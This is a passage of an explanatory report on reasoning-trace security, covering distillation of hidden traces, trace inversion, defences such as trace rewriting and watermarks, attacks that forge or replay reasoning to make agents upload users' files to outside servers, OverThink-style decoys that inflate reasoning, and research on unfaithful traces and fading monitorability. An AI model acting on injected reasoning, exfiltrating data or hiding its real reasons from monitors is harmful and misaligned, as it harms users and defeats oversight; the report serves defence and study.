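Most distillation uses supervised fine-tuning. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that each token of the teacher's reply becomes more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. If qᵢ is the i-th question and rᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the reply to it, training minimises:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(rᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, rᵢ,₁, …, rᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the student gives to the token. Every token of the reply adds a term, so a trace of 6,000 tokens gives the student much more to learn from than an answer of 100. A trace also contains the search for the solution, including checks and abandoned attempts, whereas an answer usually presents only the solution that worked.

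The loan assistant's answers would show a student model trained on them that debt repayments took 46 per cent of the applicant's income. The trace would also show which payments the assistant counted as debts and how it added them up. But it would include the assistant's inference of an illness from payments to a clinic too, and the student might learn to make such inferences.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training on a model's answers alone with training on its traces and answers. They trained two small models on replies to 10,000 problems from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.1 per cent before training, 44.0 per cent after training on R1's answers, and 59.6 per cent after training on its traces and answers. Traces didn't help on a coding test, where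 Llama's score fell from 13.1 to 9.8 per cent after the same training.

### Exact traces against summaries

The large providers show customers summaries, so they care how much worse a student does with summaries than with traces. OpenAI published a test of this in November 2026. It gave an Astra-class model programming tasks and defensive security work. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces, and followed this with light reinforcement learning for both.

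The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives scores on two tests of security skills. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. The scores are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
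| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of abilities. With this much room to reason, the exact traces did give an advantage of 8 to 10 points over summaries after reinforcement learning. But with an allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench against 13.6 per cent for the student trained on traces. Perhaps the student trained on traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

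The scores on SEC-bench Pro also suggest that hiding the trace offers limited protection. Reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student's score by 29 points, and the remaining gap was less than 8. A copier can do this part of the training alone, because rewards for correct results don't depend on the teacher. The experiment used one kind of teacher and one starting model. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the answer, is still testing other students and training methods.

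### What the companies saw and whom they blame

A provider can see requests, accounts and payment details, but it can't see what happens to the replies. To accuse a particular laboratory of distillation, it has to infer who was behind the accounts and what they did with the replies.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against its Claude models. The campaigns had different aims. According to Just Security, the one Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek effectively used Claude to grade answers for another model's reinforcement learning. Hiding Claude's reasoning does little to prevent that, since the grade appears in Claude's visible output.

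Google has also reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities with more than 100,000 prompts. In September, OpenAI disclosed the campaign that used replayed reasoning blocks. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity started at a low level on 1 July and that OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July.

| Accuser | What it observed | Whom it blames | Grounds it gave |
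|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding agents and tool use | MiniMax | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product roadmap |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Hundreds of fraudulent accounts, with later attempts to extract and reconstruct reasoning traces | Moonshot | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
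| OpenAI, September 2026 | 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July; 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July | People working on behalf of Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | No technical evidence |

OpenAI's figure of 16,000 counts attempts, and the company hasn't said how many succeeded. There is little reason to doubt the campaign took place, because Panfilov and colleagues independently showed that the method worked. But the only evidence of who ran it is OpenAI's statement. The company told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons", and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected. The pattern of requests isn't enough to identify the culprit, because Panfilov and colleagues had sent OpenAI similar requests in early July for their own study.

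Anthropic gave more detail, but outsiders can't check a match against metadata that only Anthropic holds. Moonshot didn't answer a request for comment from CyberScoop, a security news site, before an article in July. Johnson asked again for the same site in September, and his article contained no reply.

The US government has also made accusations. Quartz (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation in July, about a week after the company released Kimi K3. The surge that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July came after that release, so traces collected then can't have helped to train the released model. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies believe that the campaigns go back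 to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

### Rebuilding a trace nobody released

Someone copying a model may not need its hidden trace. Zhang and his co-authors trained a model to write a plausible trace from the question, the visible answer and the summary, if there is one. Their method, trace inversion, has three stages.

The attacker starts with a surrogate, an open model whose traces are readable. The surrogate solves 10,000 public problems, and another model condenses each trace into a summary in the style of the commercial model's. The attacker then trains an inversion model to reconstruct the surrogate's trace t from the question x, the answer y and the summary b. Training minimises −log P(t | x, y, b), which makes the real trace as probable as possible.

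Next, the attacker sends 10,000 other problems to the commercial model and saves its answers and summaries. The inversion model writes a trace for each problem. Finally, the attacker trains the student on these invented traces, each followed by the commercial model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the inversion model's traces resembled real ones using DeepSeek-R1 as the target, since its real traces were available for comparison. With a much weaker surrogate, the inversion model wrote traces that averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for the originals. Their word overlap with the originals was 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model instructed to write such traces but not trained to do so produced about 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 35.

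The main target was GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. The table gives the scores of one student, Qwen2.5-7B. The third test, LiveCodeBench, measures programming.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench (science and maths) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
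| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Rebuilt traces, with DeepSeek-R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| A weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Rebuilt traces, with the weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |

The rise on MATH500 from 68.4 per cent with answers alone to 76.0 per cent with rebuilt traces overstates what the attacker gained, because training on answers had made the student worse. The gain over the untrained student was 4.8 points. The attacker also had little reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini, since DeepSeek-R1 is roughly as good at these tests. Training directly on R1's traces, without contacting OpenAI, would have given 72.2 per cent on MATH500. It would have matched the rebuilt traces on JEEBench and beaten them on programming.

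The weak surrogate is a fairer test, because a real attacker wants a model that is better than anything it already has. Here the rebuilt traces beat the surrogate's own by 10 points on MATH500 and 12 on JEEBench. That improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, so the method does extract useful information from a model that hides its reasoning. But the student ended only two or three points above its untrained score on those tests and lost three points on programming.

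More data might change that. With 15,000 queries and the stronger surrogate, the MATH500 score reached 80.8 per cent. The paper gives both 76.0 and 77.6 per cent for what seems to be the same 10,000-query setting, so small differences are weak evidence. The 10,000 queries cost $173, which a company that trains language models can easily afford.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on hidden traces. They argue that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, although a real copier would continue with reinforcement learning. Some defences that looked effective after distillation failed after reinforcement learning. Simple attacks on data that current APIs readily return produced improvements as large as those from the full hidden traces. They conclude that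 a defence probably fails if it reveals enough information to reconstruct an approximate trace.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, in which exact traces kept a clear advantage after reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's test, the weaker student learned directly from the summaries, and the results for GPT-5.4 mini show that raw summaries can be poor training material. A competent copier would try to rebuild the traces first. OpenAI's comparison may therefore overstate how much a provider gains by hiding its traces, especially if the copier does more than light reinforcement learning.

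### Spoiling the trace for copiers

A provider that releases traces could alter them so that people can still follow them but student models learn badly from them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a defence. Students trained on the altered traces must do much worse than students trained on the originals, and the teacher's accuracy must hardly fall.

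Their best method uses a second language model to rewrite each trace before release. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose candidates, trained small student models on the rewritten traces, and kept the instructions that lowered the students' scores the most. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20 per cent on two sets of maths problems. The largest reduction in score, compared with students trained on clean traces, was 61.3 per cent.

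The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on the easier set and 22 per cent on the harder one, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. A company with a leading model shouldn't expect the same gain, because it has no stronger model to correct its model's mistakes.

Ma and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. Paraphrasing the traces before training and giving more weight to the informative steps each made the students even worse. However, they trained all the students by supervised fine-tuning and left other forms of distillation to later work. Reinforcement learning is the obvious one to try, given what Javaheri and colleagues found.

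Other defences degrade the trace as the model writes it. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token, favouring tokens that should harm a student. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for a similar purpose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how these methods can garble the text. A problem treated with ADS contains the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber", and one treated with DOGe mentions a "savings account vertical straight line".

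Nobody would train on such text without noticing. A copier who detects the defence can discard the spoiled traces or change the way it collects them, and a paying customer will stop trusting the product. Hartman and colleagues therefore treat detectability as a limit on the defence from the start. Suppose the provider adds random noise of size σ² to the model's preferences at k places in the trace. They prove that the expected difference between the altered and original probabilities, measured as KL divergence, is at most:

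kσ² / 2

If the noise at each position stays the same, changing 20 tokens instead of 2,000 lowers this limit a hundredfold. The formula covers only statistical detection, so a reader may still notice a single absurd sentence.

Hartman and colleagues' own method, TraceGuard, changes only a few sentences on which the rest of the reasoning depends. Most of these sentences state a plan or express doubt about the reasoning, and TraceGuard finds them by looking for words that mark a change of direction. They report that student models learned less from these traces than from clean ones, and that TraceGuard was competitive with ADS on measures of detectability.

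Auditors need the same sentences that a provider alters to prevent copying. If the model had written that one of the applicant's loans might already be paid off, the provider would probably alter that remark, and the trace would no longer be a reliable record of the model's reasoning. Altering traces also fails to stop trace inversion, which uses the model's answer instead of the released trace.

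### Marking the trace

Watermarking is meant to prove copying after it has happened, rather than prevent it. Ma and colleagues had their rewriter insert a secret association between a trigger phrase and a target phrase into 10 per cent of the traces. A student model trained on these traces learns to produce the target in response to the trigger, so the provider can test a suspect model by prompting it with the trigger.

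With five questions per trial, this test identified a copied Llama 3.1 8B in all 100 trials and a copied Llama 3.2 3B in 55. With 20 questions, it identified the 3B model in 99. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 2 per cent, compared with at least 76 per cent for an older watermark based on synonyms. The watermark didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy. Filtering or paraphrasing the traces didn't remove it and made the students worse at maths.

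These numbers are weaker evidence for a public accusation than they seem. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The trials also put different questions to the same few innocent models, so they provide little evidence of how often an unrelated model would produce the target by chance. Ma and colleagues also assume that the copier uses a single teacher, but a company that mixes traces from several would dilute the watermark. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody knows whether a watermark survives trace inversion.

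Even so, a watermark could provide the independently testable evidence that OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot lacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has open weights, so an independent laboratory could test it or a successor for the watermark without anyone's permission. The provider would have to disclose the trigger to that laboratory, and if the trigger became public, copiers could filter it out of later data.

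### Finding the accounts

Javaheri and colleagues think defences that work on whole batches of data could do better than those that treat each trace separately. Providers already look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI compares the features of requests and accounts, groups those that seem related, and bans the group. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer of 2026.

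Individual accounts can look ordinary. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. That is about 27 a day for each account, no more than a busy programmer might send. In OpenAI's July case, users averaged four requests each over the two days. Just Security reports that a single proxy network, which passes customers' requests through accounts it controls, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed unrelated requests into the traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

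Providers therefore also check each request. OpenAI's tests included attempts to extract reasoning from both the current question and earlier turns. For the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.9 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, Anthropic announced a two-stage classifier, which it says cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its own platform to a tenth or less of the previous level, and in some cases to below a hundredth.

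Blocking also affects honest customers. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks under 0.1 per cent of requests, and it charges for blocked requests. If the lender sent 20,000 requests a month, up to 20 might be wrongly blocked, and the lender would still pay for them. Requests that resemble extraction are the most likely to be wrongly blocked, for example when a loan officer asks the assistant to set out exactly how it reached a refusal. OpenAI trains its models to answer ordinary requests for an explanation, but its November document gives no rate for wrongly blocked ones.

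OpenAI also tightened its usage policies on 20 November 2026, expressly prohibiting attempts to extract protected reasoning. The policies also forbid customers to use its models or their output to create training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. Companies that resell direct access to its models need approval first. The lender doesn't need approval, because it builds the model into its own product. But if it planned to save money by training a small in-house model on the assistant's recommendations, it would have to check whether that model counts as a replacement.

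### Whether a trace is a trade secret

Terms of use bind only the people who accept them, so a laboratory that buys collected traces from a middleman may not be bound. But trade-secret law in both the EU and the United States can apply to someone who acquires a secret from a third party and knew, or should have known, that the third party had obtained it improperly.

Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A provider can make a good case that its hidden traces qualify, since competitors apparently go to great trouble to get them, and the provider encrypts them and trains its models not to reveal them. If a copier used false identities to open accounts, that would also help show that it acted improperly.

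A defendant would probably argue that the provider had not taken reasonable steps to keep its traces secret. Until the summer of 2026, strangers could get the provider's models to repeat its traces, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not treated Matthew Green's report of replay as a vulnerability. The argument weakens with each repair, so it would be stronger for traces taken in early July than for traces taken now.

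This law is much harder to apply to trace inversion. The provider shows its answers and summaries to every customer, so they aren't secret. Both legal systems also generally allow people to study a lawfully obtained product to work out how it functions, although in the EU a valid contract can forbid it. To stop trace inversion, a provider would have to rely mainly on its terms of use. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to reasoning traces.

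Even a strong claim is hard to enforce against a company in another country, which helps explain why providers have turned to governments. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract abilities from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction overseas models built on stolen technology, according to Quartz. He didn't say what evidence of copying the government would require.

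## Tampering with a model's reasoning

Protecting a reasoning trace from tampering matters as much as keeping it secret, because an attacker who can't read a trace may still be able to add to it. A dishonest loan applicant, for example, has little use for the model's methods, but he would gain a lot by adding a sentence to its earlier reasoning saying that it had already verified his income. If the model takes that sentence for its own conclusion, it will probably build on it without checking his payslips.

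### Why a model trusts its own reasoning

A model receives its instructions, the user's messages, documents, tool results and its own reasoning as a single stream of text. Markers called role tags separate the parts and indicate how much authority each one has. The model should treat text from a web page as information, not as instructions. Text tagged as reasoning has more influence because the model wrote it to act on, and reasoning would be pointless if the model had to justify every step again before using it.

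In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on the tags. They trained simple classifiers to identify a text's tag from a model's internal activations. They then put a whole conversation, including the model's reasoning, inside the tags for a user's message. The classifiers still identified the reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent, the same as with the correct tags, so the style of the text had more influence than its tag.

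The same researchers then had another model write fake reasoning in favour of harmful requests, and added it to the requests. This raised the share of requests that six OpenAI models complied with from at most 4 per cent to about 60 per cent on average. The GPT-5 models complied with 17 to 52 per cent, and the other three with over 80 per cent. Absurd arguments, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when the researchers kept the argument and removed the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

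These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist this attack better. Encryption doesn't help against it. Encryption prevents anyone from forging a reasoning block, but the attack put its fake reasoning in a user's message as ordinary text, which the provider never has to decrypt.

### Whether a model notices tampering

Models are poor at detecting changes to their own reasoning traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces of four open-weight models, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked them to judge whether each trace had been altered. Accuracy was usually only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Without the warning,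 the models performed at chance level.

Locating the change was even harder. When told that one step was missing or reworded, the models found the place in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. They found an inserted step that was irrelevant to the problem in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases, but a competent attacker would insert a relevant one.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found more encouraging results when they inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random text into the traces of nine open-weight models. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, and larger models recovered better. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped the models recover, and paraphrasing that removed them made the models less accurate.

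So a model can often repair a damaged trace without being able to tell that someone damaged it. But that study used only problems that all the models could already solve, so a wrong step led to a contradiction that the model could find. A sentence saying that someone has verified the applicant's income doesn't contradict anything in his file. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model would recover from a planted instruction or fact.

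### A genuine block in the wrong conversation

Nobody outside the provider can edit an encrypted reasoning block, but until the summer of 2026 an attacker could get a model to produce the desired reasoning and then move the block to another conversation. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this with two OpenAI models. They captured a block in which o4-mini had accepted an instruction to back up PowerPoint files to an outside server. They then put the block into a conversation with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to that server, even though the backup instruction appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

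Replay can also give a model a false history of cooperation. Panfilov and colleagues, citing Khalil and colleagues' *Hidden in Thought* (2026), describe how an attacker could insert compliant thoughts into an otherwise malicious exchange.

Context binding is the main defence. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a customer can use a reasoning block from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 only in the account where the model wrote it, or in an account linked to that one. The API discards blocks from any other account. This stops the attack, but a lender whose records contain a block from an unlinked account gets no warning.

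An account check also doesn't stop someone from moving a block between two applicants' files at the same lender. For affected accounts, Anthropic guards against this by returning an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed, unless the developer chooses to drop the block.

Neither check helps if an attacker planted the idea in the original conversation. Suppose an applicant hides a sentence in a bank statement and the model accepts it in its reasoning. The resulting block is genuine, belongs to the right account and follows the right messages. Binding verifies only where the reasoning came from, not whether its conclusions are sound, so the block passes every check and stays in context for later questions.

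### A session that someone else resumes

Long agent runs are expensive, so people share them for others to continue. In their other demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues poisoned such a run from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models. Near the end of the run, they inserted a block in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had accepted an instruction to keep a log of the research methods and upload it. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the run, it uploaded the log to the attacker's server after every change.

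Panfilov and colleagues give no success rate for either demonstration, so the two cases show that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. The providers have since blocked the methods used. The risk remains wherever a session keeps its reasoning when it passes from one user to another, as may happen between colleagues who share an account or between users of an open-weight model.

The recipient should treat a shared session as untrusted, like an email attachment from a stranger. If a mortgage broker sent a lender a session in which an assistant had analysed a client's file, the lender could delete all the reasoning blocks and continue from the visible text. The model would have to repeat some work, but that is worth it to remove text that nobody at the lender can inspect.

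The visible text may still contain forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested agents that had to summarise a web page and could access a file of secrets. An ordinary planted command to upload the file succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts with most models. When forged reasoning accompanied the command, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

The lender therefore also needs to limit what the agent can do after resuming. It could withhold passwords, allow connections only to a short list of addresses, and require a person's approval before any data leaves its systems. These limits would have blocked the uploads from the poisoned PostTrainBench run. They wouldn't have stopped the PowerPoint attack, in which the model only wrote a script for the user to run, so someone also has to read such scripts before running them.

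Limits on an agent's actions also do not correct a corrupted judgement. An agent that can only make recommendations can still recommend approval for all the broker's clients. To check for this, the lender could rerun a sample of those files in new sessions, using only the original documents, and compare the results.

### Forged entries in the conversation record

An application sends a conversation to the model as a structured record in which each entry has a role, such as user or assistant. OpenAI states in its API reference that messages with the assistant role are "presumed to have been generated by the model". The API does not verify this, so anyone who can add entries to the record can attribute text to the model that it did not generate.

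Suppose the lender opens its assistant to applicants through a web page that stores the conversation in the applicant's browser and sends all of it back with each question. An applicant could then add an entry in which the assistant confirms his income. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green warned that a user who can inject data into a chat this way might also insert reasoning blocks, and he advised developers to sanitise their inputs.

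The lender can prevent this by accepting conversation history only from its own server. The browser would send only the new message, and the server would add it to the stored record. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes an API that stores the history at OpenAI, but a lender that doesn't want OpenAI to store anything can keep the history in its own database.

The server should also validate the structure of each message, which is ordinary web security and takes almost no work. It can accept one text field of limited length, assign the user role itself, and reject anything else, including tool results and reasoning blocks.

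However, the permitted field or an uploaded payslip can still contain a paragraph that sounds like the model's reasoning. Models can be trained to be suspicious of such text, but Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell where reasoning came from would have to distrust its real trace too, which would make reasoning less useful. A lender can reduce the damage by taking important facts from its own records. If ordinary software checks whether an employee has verified the income before the loan is paid out, a forged sentence about it does much less harm.

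### Editing plain-text traces

If the lender runs an open-weight model itself, it stores the traces as plain text, and no provider checks them when the lender sends them back to the model. An employee or intruder with write access to the database could change "46 per cent" to "36 per cent" between the officer's first and second questions. Whoever operates an open-weight model can also write the opening of its response. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that this weakened the safeguards of every model family it examined.

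The lender can build its own version of the provider's protection. Its server could calculate an authentication tag over each trace and the conversation before it, using a key that database users don't have. It would then check the tag before every turn. For legitimate edits, such as removing the clinic's name or shortening a long trace, the server would issue a new tag and record who made the change. An administrator who controls the server and the key could still alter a trace unnoticed, unless the lender also keeps tamper-evident logs.

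Altered traces can do lasting harm if a company trains a model on them. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers altered the traces for some tasks in a model's training data and so manipulated its outputs on other, chosen tasks, with a success rate of over 70 per cent. The altered data also raised the model's benchmark scores by 10 to 15 per cent, so a company that judged the data by those scores would rate it highly. Training only on traces of known origin is safer, but it excludes many public collections.

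### Making a model reason for too long

An attacker can also make a model's answer slower and more expensive without changing it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy problems in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a question. The best decoys had many small steps that the model could check, so sudoku puzzles produced more reasoning than problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model solved the decoy in its hidden trace, then answered the user's question as usual.

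The researchers have since extended their tests to newer models and coding agents. The table shows some of their results.

| Model or agent | Task | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Questions on short passages (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| o1 | Questions on web articles (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| GPT-5 | SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20× |
| Claude 3.7 | SQuAD | 140 | 2,870 | 20× |
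| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Programming | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Programming | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | Programming | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |

The answers in these tests stayed about as accurate as before, and the agents' programs still passed all their tests. Under attack, o1 spent a little over 7,000 tokens on both question sets, and the slowdown was larger on SQuAD, at 46-fold, only because those questions normally need so little reasoning. At 100 tokens a second, a SQuAD reply would take about 75 seconds instead of two. For GPT-5, at $10 per million tokens, the extra reasoning would cost about three cents per request. One such request hardly matters, but a popular page containing a decoy could affect thousands.

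Newer models aren't more resistant to attack. Under attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 tokens, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Later researchers have looked for other ways to lengthen reasoning. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hidden triggers planted during training and inputs that stop a model from finishing normally. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding questions that cause very long reasoning. Across ten models, the replies averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. Detectors that examined both the question and the reply missed 98.4 per cent of the attacks.

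Here the attacker is the user, and the victim is whoever pays for the tokens. A subscriber who pays a flat fee can send such questions at no extra cost, and the provider pays for the tokens. The lender would also bear this cost if it offered applicants a free assistant and paid for the model by the token.

### Capping the reasoning

The obvious defence is a limit on length, but it has to cover the model's reasoning. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on the work that enters an expensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. If the lender only asked for answers under 200 words, the model could still reason for 20,000 tokens first.

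According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the thinking budget is only a target, but reasoning counts towards the maximum number of tokens for the turn, which is a firm limit. It caps the cost, but a model that uses all its tokens on a decoy may have none left for the answer, and the customer still pays. An agent also needs a limit for the whole task, because it can reason again after every tool call.

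A cap does not stop attacks that stay below it. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a cap of 32,000 tokens in which 10 per cent of the traffic was hostile. The hostile requests took 64.3 per cent of the computing time, so each used about 16 times as much as an ordinary one. The service handled roughly half as many legitimate requests as a result. A lower cap would reduce this loss, but it would also cut short the reasoning about applicants with complicated finances. A daily allowance for each user would limit a single attacker without shortening anyone's reasoning, though an attacker could open more accounts.

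Allowances don't help against a decoy in a document, because the user who triggers it is innocent. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts, and none flagged the decoys. Having another model paraphrase the documents removed most or all of the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60 per cent to between 40 and 50. The test was apparently small, since every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten.

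They also suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, so that an untrusted document can't raise it. The provider could look for decoys in the raw trace. The lender can't, but it can set an alarm on the reasoning token count, which would rise sharply if an ordinary payslip contained a puzzle. If an alarm or a cap stops the model, the lender should pass the application to a loan officer. Otherwise an applicant with three jobs and a complicated mortgage could lose a loan just because her application needs more reasoning.

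## What a trace is worth as an explanation, and who should read it

An authentication tag can show that nobody has altered a trace, but not that the trace gives the real reason for the answer. If the lender obtained the applicant's complete and authentic trace, it would find the calculation that debt repayments take 46 per cent of her income and the remark that she may be ill, but it still wouldn't know which had led to the refusal. The case for giving anyone access to traces depends partly on how well people can use them to answer such questions.

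### How a trace can mislead

A model can settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question, then write reasoning that leads to that answer. In the loan case, it might lean towards refusal on reading the clinic payments, then find a debt ratio to justify refusing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this post-hoc rationalisation and describes two other ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may need the extra computation it gets from writing more tokens, although the words don't describe that computation. It may also encode information in its choice or order of words, while a person sees only an ordinary sentence.

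Each problem needs its own test. Researchers detect rationalisation by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether it appears in the trace. They test whether the model uses its written steps by deleting or altering some and seeing whether the answer gets worse. They look for hidden codes by paraphrasing the trace and seeing whether the model does worse with the new wording.

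In the paraphrasing test, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the trace contained a code. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing can also make a model less accurate by removing expressions of doubt. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish results from a whole set of tests, and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't yet do so.

### What the hint tests found

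The best-known evidence of unfaithful traces comes from tests with hints. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily faithful.

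With rates like these, an auditor can learn much more from an admission than from silence. Suppose she thinks, before reading the trace, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the clinic payments influenced the refusal. Suppose also that the model admits such an influence 39 per cent of the time, as R1 did with hints, and wrongly claims one 2 per cent of the time. If the model wrote that the payments counted against the applicant, the probability rises to 83 per cent:

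0.2 × 0.39 / (0.2 × 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.83

If it wrote nothing of the kind, the probability falls only to 13 per cent:

0.2 × 0.61 / (0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.13

The 20 and 2 per cent figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever false admissions are rare. The actual remark about the applicant's health is harder to interpret, because the model noted a possible illness without writing that it counted against her.

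Tests that use hints may make traces look less faithful than they are, since a model can use a hint without writing anything down. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes research by Google DeepMind showing that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task. A model needs written steps to add up a dozen debts, but it can mark someone down for visiting a clinic without writing any. The applicant's trace should therefore be better evidence of how the model arrived at 46 per cent than of why it recommended refusal.

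*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the steps a model took (process) and why it gave a particular answer (influence). As its title indicates, monitoring can fail even on tasks where the model depends on its trace. The applicant's complaint is about influence, so the lender can't assume that a trace with sound arithmetic shows everything that affected the result.

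### Why newer traces may reveal less

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability to monitor traces as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the paper. Traces can be informative because a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, or because it tends to do so even when it doesn't need to, but both the need and the tendency can weaken.

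OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured what models can do without a trace and how well they can control what their traces contain. It found that models reason better without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

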